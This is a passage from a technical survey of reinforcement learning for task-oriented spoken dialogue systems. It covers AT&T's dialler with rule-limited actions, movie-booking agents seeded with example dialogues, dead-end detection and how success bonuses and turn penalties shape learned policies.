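Ending a call too soon can look harmless for similar reasons. The flight policy never closed a call on its own, because the recordings used one label for both greetings and goodbyes, and the learner associated that label with the start of a call. Henderson and colleagues added a rule that ended the call after the caller's first reply to the first flight offer. For comparison, they also cut off the recorded COMMUNICATOR calls after the first offer, which raised the average score from 103.6 to 127.1, almost entirely because fewer actions were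 counted. Real callers may have used the missing part of the call to turn down the first flight and ask for another, but the score gave that part almost no credit. The simulated callers couldn't object to a wrong flight, because they never named an actual city or date.

Making those callers less patient would not have fully fixed the score, because it counts filled and confirmed slots whether or not the caller gets a flight. Suppose a caller gives all four details in answer to two questions, confirms two of them one at a time and then hangs up in frustration. That call scores 146, while a call that ends with the right flight after two questions and no confirmations scores 97.

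## A telephone dialler with hand-written limits on a learned policy

A designer who dislikes what a learned policy does can change the reward or the simulated callers and train again, or can keep both and remove the unwanted actions. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, tried the second approach at AT&T on a telephone dialler, which connects callers to the employee they name.

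### Rules that a reward can't guarantee

Williams gave the example of a system that sells tickets, which should obviously never print one before asking for the origin city. A hand-written program can enforce this with a single condition. A learner may take any action at any time, and the designer has no direct way to build in the rule. The system has to learn from its rewards not to print early, and nobody can be sure that it will avoid doing so in every call.

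Commercial systems have many such rules. AT&T's patent on the method, *System and method for generating manually designed and automatically optimized spoken dialog systems*, gives the examples of always asking a yes/no question before a money transfer and reading out important terms and conditions before printing a ticket. Williams (2010), in *Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs*, added rules against actions that are "just silly", such as opening a call with a confirmation or saying "Welcome" partway through.

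The ticket-booking simulation used penalties to discourage such actions, including 100 points for greeting the caller in mid-call. Williams now saw several drawbacks to penalties. The model has to track extra facts, such as whether the system has asked for the origin city, so that the penalty applies at the right times. Designers aren't used to expressing rules as numbers. A penalty also expresses only a preference, and even a huge one may have no effect in situations where the learner has rarely tried the action.

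### How the two parts share the decision

In the AT&T method, an ordinary hand-written controller runs alongside the learned policy. At each turn, the controller consults its record of the call and lists one or more permitted actions. The learned part estimates the return of each listed action, and the system takes the one with the highest estimate:

a* = argmax over a in G(n) of Q(x, a)

Here G(n) is the list of actions for the controller's current state n, and x is a short description of the situation, drawn from the controller's record and the system's belief. If the list contains one action, the learner has no choice. If it always contains every action, the system is an ordinary learned one. A designer can therefore decide how much to leave to learning in each situation.

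The controller also supplies the wording. "First and last name?" and "Sorry, name please?" are the same action to the learner, so the designer can fit each prompt to its context without giving the learner more to learn. Confirming any of thousands of names also counts as one action, "confirm the most likely name". In other systems that compress actions like this, a policy may choose an action that is invalid in the actual situation, and the system then needs a fallback (Gašić, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2009, *Back-off action selection in summary space-based POMDP dialogue systems*). In the AT&T method, the learner scores only actions that the controller has already allowed.

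A hand-written version of the dialler had been answering daily calls in AT&T's research lab for several years. It covered 50,000 employees, some of whom shared a name or had both an office and a mobile number. Williams changed it to list actions under these rules:

| Situation | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| First turn | Ask for the name |
| The system has recognised a name | Ask for the name again, or ask the caller to confirm it |
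| Several employees share the name | Also ask for the city and state |
| The employee has two kinds of phone | Also ask which one to call |
| The system has asked for confirmation | Also transfer the call |

The learner based its choice on five inputs: the belief in the most likely employee, the belief in the type of phone, how many types of phone the employee had, whether others shared the name, and whether the system had asked for confirmation. The reward subtracted 1 point for each system action, added 20 for a correct transfer and subtracted 20 for a wrong one. Because a correct transfer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, an extra action was worth taking if it raised the chance of a correct transfer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

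### A call to Junlan Feng

Williams (2008), *Demonstration of a POMDP Voice Dialer*, shows a call in which someone asks for Junlan Feng. On the first turn the system can only ask for the name. The recogniser returns "Junlan Feng" with low confidence, so the system asks again and gets the same low-confidence result. A conventional dialler that rejects doubtful answers would have discarded both. The belief combines them, and the repetition is evidence for the name because a recogniser is unlikely to pick the same wrong name out of 50,000 twice unless two names sound alike. The system then asks the caller to confirm the name, hears "yes" and dials. The call takes four actions and has a return of 16.

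Without the rule about confirmation, the system could have dialled after the second answer and avoided a one-point penalty. Whether it should have depends on the belief. Suppose that after a "no" the system would need three more actions and would then transfer the caller correctly 95% of the time, for an expected return of 15. If it can rely on the caller's reply, confirming is better whenever the belief is below about 97%. At 99%, having to confirm lowers the expected return by about 0.6 points. Judged by the reward, the rule therefore makes the system confirm slightly too often. That loss is modest for a call to a colleague and easy to accept for a money transfer, where a mistake could do far more harm than a penalty of 20 suggests.

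### Training with and without the rules

Williams compared three diallers in simulation: the original hand-written one, a learned one that followed the rules, and a learned one that could take any action on any turn. The unrestricted dialler could transfer a call without confirming the name, or ask for a city when only one employee had that name. The two learned diallers had the same reward, simulated callers and learning method. Each trained on between 10 and 10,000 dialogues with randomly chosen actions, and Williams tested the resulting policy on 1,000 more dialogues. He repeated this ten times for each amount of training.

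With enough training, both learned diallers reached roughly the same completion rate and did better than the hand-written one. The restricted learner needed many fewer dialogues to do so, and its average reward varied less between the ten runs. Dialogue length stayed close to four system turns for all three. The demonstration paper reports that the learned dialler with rules completed 97% of calls, compared with 92% for the hand-written one. Williams didn't give average returns in that paper, but if every call took four actions and every failure was a wrong transfer, the returns would be about 14.8 and 12.8.

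The rules probably sped up learning because they made the random training calls more useful. For an employee with a unique name and one number, the shortest good call asks for the name, confirms it and transfers. A learner that picks at random from five actions makes that call one time in 125. In a fifth of its calls, it transfers the caller before asking anything. Under the rules, if the recogniser returns a name on the first attempt, the learner has one option on the first turn, two on the second and three on the third, so it makes the good call one time in six. The learner can combine steps from different calls, so no single call has to contain the whole sequence, but it does need enough examples of each step.

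Since the unrestricted learner eventually caught up, its worse policies after little training were due to a lack of data and were not the best ones under the reward. Williams had seen in early experiments that situations with only a few examples gave bad estimates and "spurious policies", and he had added a smoothing step that borrowed examples from similar situations. The equal results also suggest that the rules removed little of value, at least for these simulated callers.

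Better learning methods can also make training steadier. In *Reinforcement learning for dialog management using least-squares Policy iteration and fast feature selection*, Li, Williams and Balakrishnan (2009) tested an algorithm that automatically selects the useful facts about a dialogue. It was more stable in simulation than an algorithm taken from a working dialogue system. But no learning method guarantees that the system will never transfer money before checking a password.

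The advantage over the hand-written dialler is harder to interpret. Williams trained and tested the policies on the same simulator, and he used the same 320 recorded calls to estimate both the simulator and the belief's models of callers and recognition errors. The original dialler kept only the most recently recognised name. Some of the five-point gain may therefore have come from the belief instead of the learned choices, and a hand-written policy with a belief would have been a useful fourth system to compare. In his 2010 talk, Williams listed results for a tourist-information system by Thomson and Young. Tracking several possible states raised task completion from 65% to 84%, but a learned policy completed only 75% of tasks against a baseline of 84%.

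Williams installed one of the restricted policies on the lab's telephone system next to the old dialler and began collecting calls, but the two 2008 papers report no results from real callers.

### Paek's case for rules

Two years before the dialler papers, Paek asked whether reinforcement learning was ready for commercial dialogue systems and answered "Probably not." Much of his case concerned the reward, which he called "perhaps the most hand-crafted aspect" of the method. The learned policy depended on a few numbers that someone had nearly always set by intuition, even though the method was supposed to spare developers from writing a policy by hand. Behaviour was also very sensitive to those numbers, which is partly why he thought some developers would do better to write rules.

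Paek's other main concern was control. Developers can't easily inspect several components of a dialogue system, including the speech recogniser, but the policy affects callers most because it decides everything the system does. It was therefore especially serious that a single odd action was hard to correct. Paek pointed to speech recognition, where commercial developers mostly used hand-written grammars even though statistical language models had been around for longer. He took this as a sign that they wanted to be able to predict the result of a change. This comparison is evidence of what developers prefer, but it doesn't show which systems serve callers better.

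Researchers had not agreed on which facts a system should track, and a developer who added one after launch had to retrain the whole policy. Paek also doubted that every dialogue has a goal that a designer can write as a sum of rewards. He thought systems that choose the best immediate action might respond better when a caller suddenly became frustrated, but nobody had compared them with policies that plan for the whole dialogue.

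Paek still considered reinforcement learning the best hope for automating these decisions. Even if developers went on to edit a learned policy, it could save them time as a first draft. The edited policy would no longer be optimal, but the original had been optimal only for its training data. He also suggested separating out the decisions that developers might not mind leaving to reinforcement learning, such as when to confirm. The dialler divides decisions in a similar way.

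To win developers over completely, he wrote, researchers would have to show that learned policies always beat hand-written ones, in every domain. They haven't shown this. In Williams's 2010 talk, the learned policy completed more tasks in five of the six comparisons and fewer in the other. But nobody holds hand-written policies to so strict a standard, and developers use them without proof that they are the best available.

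The AT&T method addresses the complaint about control fairly well. If users report that the system transfers them too early, a developer can remove the transfer from the list of allowed actions for that situation, and it won't happen there again. However, the system's scores for earlier actions may still reflect the option to transfer, so the rest of the policy may need retraining.

The method helps much less with setting the reward. In his 2010 chapter, Williams acknowledged that researchers didn't understand well how to set it, and that practitioners tried different values until the policy looked reasonable. The rules leave fewer unreasonable policies to reject, but the designer still has to recognise them. Williams reported results for only one set of reward weights, so the dialler experiments don't show whether the rules made behaviour less sensitive to the weights. Later experiments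 in six search domains directly measured the effect of changing the success bonus.

### Faults that the rules still allow

Designers can forbid only the faults they anticipate. In the ticket-booking simulation, the system surprised its designers by asking callers to confirm cities they had never mentioned. A rule against this would have been easy to write once the designers had seen it happen.

The same rule, a ban on confirming anything the caller hasn't mentioned, could have done harm in the dialler. Williams found that when two employees shared a name, the learned policy sometimes used a yes/no confirmation to tell them apart, which the conventional dialler didn't do. If the system asks whether the caller wants the Jason Williams in Florham Park, either answer identifies the right employee, and recognisers handle "yes" and "no" better than city names. The rule would have forbidden this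 efficient question because the caller had given a name but no location.

The system can also take a permitted action too early. The dialler had to ask for confirmation before a transfer, but the rule didn't require the caller to say yes. Suppose the reply is unclear and the system gives the name a probability of 80%. Transferring immediately returns 11 points on average. Asking for the name again, confirming it and then transferring returns 15 if it succeeds 95% of the time, so the best policy asks again. With a turn penalty of 4 instead of 1, the two options return 8 and 6, and the best policy transfers the call, sending one in five of these callers to the wrong person without breaking any rule. Avoiding this fault therefore depends on keeping the turn penalty low. A stricter rule that required a "yes" would also prevent it, but could block the transfer for callers whose "yes" the recogniser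 kept missing.

The rules that Williams described also put no limit on how often the system could ask for a name. A designer could add one, as NJFun's designers did when they allowed at most two requests for each detail. But Williams warned that the learner's estimates of future reward may be wrong because the permitted actions don't depend only on the facts it uses. If the designer capped requests without adding the count to those facts, the learner would estimate the same return for a call with two requests left as for one with none.

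## Movie-ticket booking agents that rarely saw a success

The rules in AT&T's dialler left so few choices that a learner picking at random would complete a simple call about one time in six. Movie-ticket booking agents had many more actions and no such rules. Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *BBQ-Networks* that these agents learned nothing useful unless they started with a few examples of successful dialogues. The 2017 version of the paper used a different reward, with penalties for failure and for every turn, but the agents still needed the examples.

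### A neural network in place of the table

Lipton and colleagues represented each state as 268 numbers, which covered the customer's and agent's latest acts, the details already given, the turn count and the number of matching films in the database. With so many possible states, most rows of an ordinary Q-learning table would stay empty.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the description of the state and outputs an estimated return for every action. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the squared error

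[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]².

As in the table version, the first two terms are the target for the estimate. The second set of weights, θ⁻, is an older copy of the network's weights that the learner updates only occasionally, so that the target doesn't move at every step. The learner also stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so one dialogue can contribute to many updates.

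The standard agent explored by occasionally taking a random action. Lipton and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian agent, which has a probability distribution for each network weight instead of a single value. At every turn, the Bayesian agent samples one set of weights from these distributions and takes the action that looks best under those weights. If it has little data about a situation, different samples lead it to try different actions.

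Both agents had 39 actions. They could greet, thank, deny, confirm or close, and they could ask for or state the value of each slot. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes the simulated customers. Each customer has a goal taken from 280 recorded dialogues, such as two tickets for a particular film tomorrow evening, and may also have questions. A dialogue succeeds only if the agent answers every question and books tickets that meet all the customer's requirements within the turn limit.

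This test is much stricter than the one in the AT&T flight simulation, where presenting any flight was enough. In one sample dialogue, a rule-based agent books three tickets for the right film on the right day and still fails, because it never told the customer the theatre or the starting time. The test is too strict when no showing meets the customer's requirements, because the dialogue counts as a failure even if the agent correctly says so. With a turn penalty and little discounting, the agent maximizes its reward with such a customer by failing as quickly as possible.

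### Why random choices didn't book a ticket

In another sample dialogue, a person playing the agent asks five questions, announces the booking and says thanks. An agent choosing at random from 39 actions would produce those seven actions in that order about once in 137 billion attempts. The five questions can come in any order, which improves the odds to about one in 1.1 billion.

Extra actions don't always ruin a booking, so the true odds are better than that. But even if extra actions were always harmless and the agent had 20 turns, it would take the seven necessary actions in a suitable order in fewer than one dialogue in 10,000. In practice, a random agent often says goodbye too soon or announces a booking before it has the details. Lipton and colleagues report that a randomly exploring learner had no success in thousands of dialogues.

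The Bayesian agent had the same problem, because it also explores at random until it has some useful data. Lipton and colleagues tried giving agents an extra reward for surprising outcomes, which encourages them to visit unfamiliar situations. In the 2017 experiments, no agent succeeded even once without outside examples.

### Two rewards for failing

The 2016 version gave 50 points for success and none for failure, with no turn penalty. The 2017 version gave 40 for success and deducted 10 for failure and 1 for every turn. The table shows the undiscounted returns.

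| Dialogue | 2016 reward | 2017 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closes on the first turn | 0 | −11 |
| Fails after 20 turns | 0 | −30 |
| Fails after 40 turns | 0 | −50 |
| Books the right tickets in seven turns | 50 | 33 |

Under the 2016 reward, an agent that always fails receives only zero rewards. Lipton and colleagues found that without examples, the network learned to assign a value of zero to every action. Those estimates matched the rewards it had received perfectly, but they gave no basis for preferring any action, including closing early.

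Under the 2017 reward, a failed dialogue scores highest if the agent closes it at once. Suppose an agent chooses actions at random, never succeeds and has up to 20 turns. Two of its 39 actions, "thanks" and "closing", end the conversation, so its dialogues last about 13 turns on average and return about −23. Closing at once returns 12 points more, and the agent would soon have plenty of evidence for this because random choices produce many short dialogues.

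Lipton and colleagues don't report that any agent learned to close early, so this is an inference from the reward. It is plausible because the AT&T flight system closed dialogues immediately in the early part of its training. Early closing would also be hard to unlearn. An agent that prefers to close in every state but acts randomly on 10% of its turns would complete a given seven-action booking 10 million times less often than an agent that always acts randomly.

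The inference also assumes little discounting, because a longer dialogue postpones the failure penalty. Asking one useless question and then closing returns −1 − 11γ, where γ is the discount factor. This is better than the −11 from closing immediately if γ is below about 0.91, so an agent that expected to fail would then do better to prolong the dialogue.

The simulator's code may have made closing more attractive than it appears in the table. Li, Lipton and colleagues write that every dialogue that doesn't meet the conditions for success is a failure, but in their printed code the "closing" action ends the dialogue and leaves its status as "no outcome yet". If the failure penalty applies only to dialogues marked as failures, closing at once returns −1 instead of −11. With eight turns left, continuing would then have the higher expected reward only if the chance of success were above 36%,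 compared with 16% if closing counts as a failure. Lipton and colleagues adapted this simulator but don't explain how they scored an agent that used this action.

Changing the reward weights would not have produced any bookings. An agent that never earns the success bonus learns the same thing whether the bonus is 40 or 4,000. Removing the turn penalty wouldn't have helped either, because the 2016 agents had none and still learned nothing useful without examples. The problem was the learner's experience, so a designer who adjusted the reward could have wasted a lot of time.

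### Starting with someone else's successes

Lipton and colleagues solved the problem by putting dialogues from a simple rule-based agent into the replay memory before training began. The rule-based agent succeeded only 18.3% of the time, so 100 of its dialogues contained about 18 successes. In the 2016 experiments, 50 dialogues with about 10 successes also worked. The 2017 version of the paper reports that even one successful dialogue could be enough.

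A single example can have such a large effect because the learner reuses it. Suppose the memory contains a successful seven-turn dialogue. Ignoring discounting, the network can learn that the last action was worth 39 points, since it earned the bonus of 40 and lost 1 for the turn. The action before it is then worth 38, and so on back to the first, which is worth 33. Closing at once is worth −11, so beginning with a question now has the higher estimated value. The agent can later improve on the rule-based agent's policy by trying other actions.

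With 1,000 pre-filled dialogues, the Bayesian agent learned quickly but ended up performing worse than with 100. Lipton and colleagues suggested discarding the pre-filled dialogues once the agent reached a certain level of performance.

In *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a similar rule for a related movie-booking agent. They kept the early experiences in memory until the agent succeeded as often as a rule-based one, then emptied it and refilled it with the agent's own dialogues. The table shows success rates when the simulator introduced errors into the agent's understanding of the customer.

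| Error rate | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 90% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% |
| 20% | 12% | 76% |

A poor set of rules was therefore enough to start a much better policy. The comparison is weaker evidence about well-designed rules, since an agent that fails 59% of the time even with no errors leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Learned agents also adapted to quirks of the simulator. Li, Lipton and colleagues describe film-search agents that used a simplified version of the simulator. The simulated user often gave the wrong critics' rating, so all the learned policies tended to ask for it several times. In one sample dialogue, the user answers 7.5 twice, then 4.0. Repeating the question made sense with that user, but a real person might have lost patience.

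### What the agents learned with help

In the main 2017 experiment, Lipton and colleagues trained the agents on 20,000 simulated dialogues, tested them on 10,000 more, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50.3% | 10.7 |
| Standard | 26.9% | 0.9 |

Both agents had the same reward and the same number of borrowed dialogues, so the Bayesian agent's score shows that a much better policy than the standard agent's was possible under that reward. Two other ways of exploring did no better than the standard one. Lipton and colleagues also tested the agents with real people, in 398 dialogues across several versions. When the agents had trained with all the slots from the start, the Bayesian one succeeded significantly more often and received better ratings.

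In a second experiment, the agents began with only the essential details and gained a new one, such as the actor or the price, after every 500 dialogues. The best Bayesian variant, which had the extra reward for surprises, reached a 71% success rate, compared with 35% for the standard agent.

The scores from the main experiment are also some indirect evidence about early endings. If every failure lost 10 points, the standard agent's end-of-dialogue reward averaged 0.269 × 40 − 0.731 × 10, or about 3.5. Its average total reward was 0.9, so it lost only about 2.6 points per dialogue to turn penalties. The same calculation gives a loss of 4.4 points for the Bayesian agent.

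The trained agent in the simulator paper took five turns in each of its successful sample dialogues. If the standard agent's successes took at least that long, its failures lasted only about two or three turns on average, depending on whether the last turn carried a penalty. The agent may have ended those failed dialogues with an early goodbye, or tried to book tickets before it had all the details. If closing a dialogue did not incur the failure penalty, this estimate is too low.

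Such short failures would mostly have been mistakes under the reward. With four turns left, giving up is best only if the chance of success is below 8%, but the Bayesian agent satisfied half of the simulated customers. Even with borrowed successful dialogues, the standard agent seems to have learned a policy well short of the best one.

### Conversations that can no longer succeed

An agent may also fail because of a mistake it made several turns earlier and can't repair. Zhao, Dastani and colleagues (2024), in *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends*, call a state a dead end if the dialogue will fail whatever the agent does next. In one of their examples, a customer wants two tickets for *Creed* in Los Angeles tomorrow and asks which theatre is showing it. The agent names the theatre with the most matching entries before asking for the date. That theatre has no suitable showing tomorrow, so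 once the customer gives the date, nothing in the database matches. A misunderstanding can have the same effect, as when the system hears "CA" instead of "LA".

Zhao and colleagues detect a dead end by watching the number of matching database entries. If it falls to zero while the dialogue is still going on, the system restores its record to the last state with a match and chooses another action. They tested two ways of choosing it:

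- **Information gain.** If the agent needs more details, it asks the question that should narrow the search most. Suppose eight showings remain, two on each of four days. Asking for the date reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1, a gain of 2 bits. If every showing has enough seats, asking how many tickets the customer wants gains nothing.
- **Blocking.** The agent can't repeat the action that led to the dead end, but otherwise chooses for itself.

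The system also stores the bad action in the replay memory with an extra penalty, which identifies the mistake directly. With only a penalty at the end, the learner has to infer which of many earlier actions caused the failure.

The training reward was 60 points for success, −30 for failure and −1 per turn, with a limit of 30 turns. The next table shows simulated success rates at the end of training and the share of the remaining failures that involved a dead end.

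| Task | Standard agent | Information gain | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies: success | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Movies: failures with a dead end | 64% | 3% | 23% |
| Restaurants: success | 41% | 76% | 77% |
| Restaurants: failures with a dead end | 83% | 7% | 30% |
| Taxis: success | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Taxis: failures with a dead end | 88% | 8% | 29% |

Information gain worked less well when the simulator introduced errors, because the agent calculated the gain from wrong details. The errors affected blocking less. In a test with 68 people, the success rate for booking movies was 38% with the standard agent, 50% with information gain and 48% with blocking. The testers could stop a dialogue that was making no progress, and they often did with the standard agent.

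In a true dead end, the agent has no chance of success, so without discounting, ending the dialogue immediately gives the highest return. Reducing the turn penalty to stop the agent from hanging up on these customers would only waste more of their time. Preventing or undoing the earlier mistake would give them a chance of getting a ticket.

### Do constant turn penalties end conversations early?

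Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuL^π*, states that a small constant penalty on each turn "may lead to ending the conversation prematurely". The paper gives no citation or experiment to support this claim, which Khandelwal uses to argue for a reward based on the quality of every reply. The paper is about open-ended chat, where the agent has no task, such as booking tickets, to abandon.

Khandelwal's simulated conversations end when the agent gives a dull answer such as "I don't know", repeats itself or reaches the turn limit. With a turn penalty, the agent might learn to say "I don't know" to end the conversation early, but Khandelwal didn't test this.

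Zhao and colleagues report what looks like the opposite problem. After 150 rounds of training on restaurant bookings, the standard agent succeeded in only 5% of dialogues. Its dialogues averaged 29.75 turns, just under the limit of 30, even though the reward included a constant turn penalty. By the end of training, success had risen to 41% and the average length had fallen to 23 turns.

Discounting may be part of the reason. With a discount factor of 0.95, postponing a failure penalty of 30 by one turn saves about 1.5 points, while the extra turn loses only 1. The 30-turn limit counts both speakers' turns, so the agent has about 15. A dialogue that fails immediately returns about −30, and one that fails at the limit returns about −25. An agent that expected to fail would therefore have a reason to stall. Zhao and colleagues don't suggest this explanation, and the agent may simply not have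 learned how to finish a booking.

The effect of a 1-point turn penalty can vary greatly with the rewards given at the end of the dialogue. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes another movie-booking agent, which earned 15 points for success and nothing for failure, with a limit of 15 turns. If it succeeded on the last permitted turn, its return was 0, only one point better than if it had quit on the first turn. The table compares three reward schemes with the same turn penalty, assuming no discounting and that quitting counts as failure.

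| Reward | Success bonus | Failure penalty | Break-even gain for one turn | Chance of success needed to continue for eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Optimization* | 15 | 0 | 6.7 points | 53% |
| Lipton and colleagues, 2017 | 40 | 10 | 2 points | 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60 | 30 | 1.1 points | 9% |

An agent with a 30% chance of success and eight turns left should give up under the first reward and continue under the other two. But if it has never seen a success, it may estimate its chances at zero and give up or stall under all three.

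## Six search domains trained with different success bonuses

The three movie-booking agents in that comparison also had different learning methods and simulated customers, so their results can't isolate the effect of the reward weights. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues at Cambridge tested this more directly in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained systems that helped simulated users find restaurants, hotels, televisions and laptops, and compared policies that differed only in the success bonus.

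The researchers started with a reward of 20 points for success and −1 for each turn, with no penalty for failure. Earlier work at Cambridge had made this scheme customary, and they said they used it for consistency with that work. In every domain, an extra turn breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. But a user could state 3 requirements for a Cambridge restaurant and 11 for a laptop, so a system that asked about each one separately would lose 3 points in the restaurant domain and 11 in the laptop domain, more than half the success bonus.

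### One policy for nine weightings

The obvious way to look for a better bonus is to train a separate policy for each candidate. With nine candidates and 1,000 training dialogues for each, that takes 9,000 dialogues per domain. Ultes and colleagues needed only 3,000, because they used multi-objective reinforcement learning. This keeps success and length as separate rewards and trains a single policy that takes their weights as an input:

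1. Before each training dialogue, the program draws a weight for success and a weight for length at random.
2. The system talks to a simulated user, and the program records the belief, the action and the weights at every turn.
3. At the end, the program subtracts 2 × the length weight for each turn and, if the dialogue succeeded, adds 40 × the success weight.
4. The learner updates its estimated returns for the actions it took in those situations with those weights.
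5. After training, the researchers set the weights to nine fixed pairs, from 0.1 for success and 0.9 for length to the reverse, and test the policy on 300 dialogues with each pair.

For example, a successful eight-turn dialogue earns 28 − 4.8 = 23.2 points with weights of 0.7 for success and 0.3 for length, but only 12 − 11.2 = 0.8 points with the weights reversed. Equal weights give the usual success bonus of 20 points and penalty of 1 point per turn.

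The estimates came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar returns. The weights were part of the situation, so a dialogue with a success weight of 0.7 also improved the estimates for a weight of 0.6. The simulated error rate was 15%, and the researchers averaged the results of five training runs. The next table gives the equivalent success bonus for each of the nine success weights when the turn penalty is 1.

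| Success weight | Equivalent bonus | Break-even gain for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 45 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 11.7 points |
| 0.4 | 13.3 | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 points |
| 0.6 | 30 | 3.3 points |
| 0.7 | 46.7 | 2.1 points |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1.3 points |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.6 points |

In every domain, the success rate rose with the success bonus and then levelled off. The break-even gains suggest why. Raising the bonus from 80 to 180 changes whether a turn is worth taking only if the turn adds between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points to the chance of success, and few questions add so little. With a bonus of 2.2, even a six-turn dialogue that is certain to succeed returns −3.8, which is worse than saying goodbye on the first turn.

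Ultes and colleagues chose a weight for each domain by hand, considering both success and dialogue length. They picked points near the start of the plateau but not at its edge, in case the curves were slightly inaccurate. The bonuses therefore reflect the researchers' judgement of how many turns a success is worth.

### Results with the new bonuses

They then trained ordinary policies with the chosen bonuses and a turn penalty of 1, and compared them with policies trained with the usual bonus of 20. Each policy had 4,000 training dialogues.

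| Domain | Possible requirements | New bonus | Success with 20 | Success with new bonus | Turns with 20 | Turns with new bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
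| Televisions | 6 | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 11 | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The researchers report that all six differences in success were statistically significant. Success rose most in the laptop domain, by 10 dialogues per 100, while dialogues there became 1.2 turns longer on average. The bonuses for the two San Francisco domains are uncertain. The weights in the paper's text imply 30 for restaurants and 47 for hotels, but these values are reversed in its results table.

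Success fell only in Cambridge restaurants, which was also the one domain with a smaller bonus than before. The multi-objective curve had been misleading there. When Ultes and colleagues later trained separate policies for each weighting, the results resembled the multi-objective curves in almost every other domain, but not in this one. They thought the Gaussian process relied on too simple an assumption about how returns change with the weights, and suggested setting a minimum weight for success.

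### Better by the old score too

A policy trained with a larger success bonus should accept longer dialogues in exchange for more successes, so a higher success rate doesn't show that it has learned better. A fairer test is to score both sets of policies by the original reward, 20 × the success rate minus the average number of turns.

| Domain | Trained on 20 | Trained on new bonus | Difference |
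|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 11.36 | 10.94 | −0.42 |
| Cambridge hotels | 6.92 | 7.76 | +0.84 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 3.98 | 4.04 | +0.06 |
| San Francisco hotels | 5.34 | 5.88 | +0.54 |
| Televisions | 7.74 | 8.70 | +0.96 |
| Laptops | 1.42 | 2.22 | +0.80 |

In five domains, the policy trained with the larger bonus scores higher even on the reward that the other policy was trained to maximise. The margin for San Francisco restaurants is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures. The other four margins are harder to dismiss, but the researchers tested only the success rates for significance, so some may be partly due to chance.

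The policies trained with a bonus of 20 must have fallen short of the optimum for the original reward, since better policies existed under it. The larger bonus therefore improved learning as well as changing the trade-off. In Cambridge restaurants, similarly, the smaller bonus seems to have made learning worse. When both policies are scored with a bonus of 14, the one trained with 14 gets about 5.8 and the one trained with 20 gets about 6.0.

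Ultes and colleagues don't discuss why this happened, but one likely reason lies in early training. Suppose a half-trained laptop system succeeds in 30% of its eight-turn dialogues. With a bonus of 20, those dialogues return −2 on average, which is worse than ending at once. With a bonus of 47, they return about 6. With the smaller bonus, the system may therefore learn to avoid long dialogues before it succeeds often enough to make them worthwhile. This would be a milder form of the problem that made the AT&T flight system hang up early in its training.

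The size of the rewards may also matter, because Gaussian-process learners usually assume a fixed amount of random variation in the returns, and a larger bonus is easier to distinguish from it. The paper doesn't report a test of this, such as training with a bonus of 47 and a turn penalty of 2.35, which has the same trade-off as 20 and 1. If the policy still improved, the larger numbers would be responsible.

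Either way, the best bonus for training may be larger than the one that expresses what the designer wants. A designer who thinks a success is worth 20 turns could train policies with several bonuses and keep the policy that scores best when the bonus is 20. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, built a similar idea into learning. Their neural network also takes the weights as an input, but when it updates its estimates for one weighting, it can use a better course of action found under another. In tests on several tasks, including task-oriented dialogue, it did better than methods that update each weighting separately.

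### Rushed offers and repeated questions

Ultes and colleagues wrote that if the success bonus is too large, the system may take irritating actions, such as repeating a question, as long as the dialogue eventually succeeds. If the bonus is too small, they wrote, the system may offer something unsuitable before it knows what the user needs. They recorded only success and dialogue length, so they measured neither problem. The laptop policy trained with a bonus of 20 had shorter dialogues and more failures, which is consistent with rushed offers, but a system can fail quickly for other reasons.

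A rushed offer is sometimes the best policy. Suppose the system knows what food the user wants and where, but not the price range, and only half of the matching restaurants have the right price. Asking about the price and then making an offer takes two turns. Making an offer immediately takes one turn half the time. Otherwise, the user objects to the price and the system makes a second offer, unless the user has already left.

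| Users who leave after a wrong offer | Average turns if the system offers first | Success lost by offering first | Asking first is better if the bonus is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0 points | Never better |
| 4% | 1.48 | 2 points | 26 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 10 points | 6 |

If 4% of users leave, the best policy is to rush the offer when the success bonus is 20 and to ask first when it is 30. If simulated users never leave, rushing is best with any bonus, because a wrong offer is a quick way to find out the price range. The designer would then have to change the simulated users or add a penalty for wrong offers.

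A rushed closing is harder for the user to correct. Users in these domains could also ask for details such as a phone number. Suppose the system has made a good offer and can either say goodbye or spend a turn checking whether the user needs anything else. If an unanswered question makes the dialogue a failure, checking raises the expected reward under a bonus of 20 only when more than 5% of users still have a question. With a bonus of 47, the threshold is about 2%.

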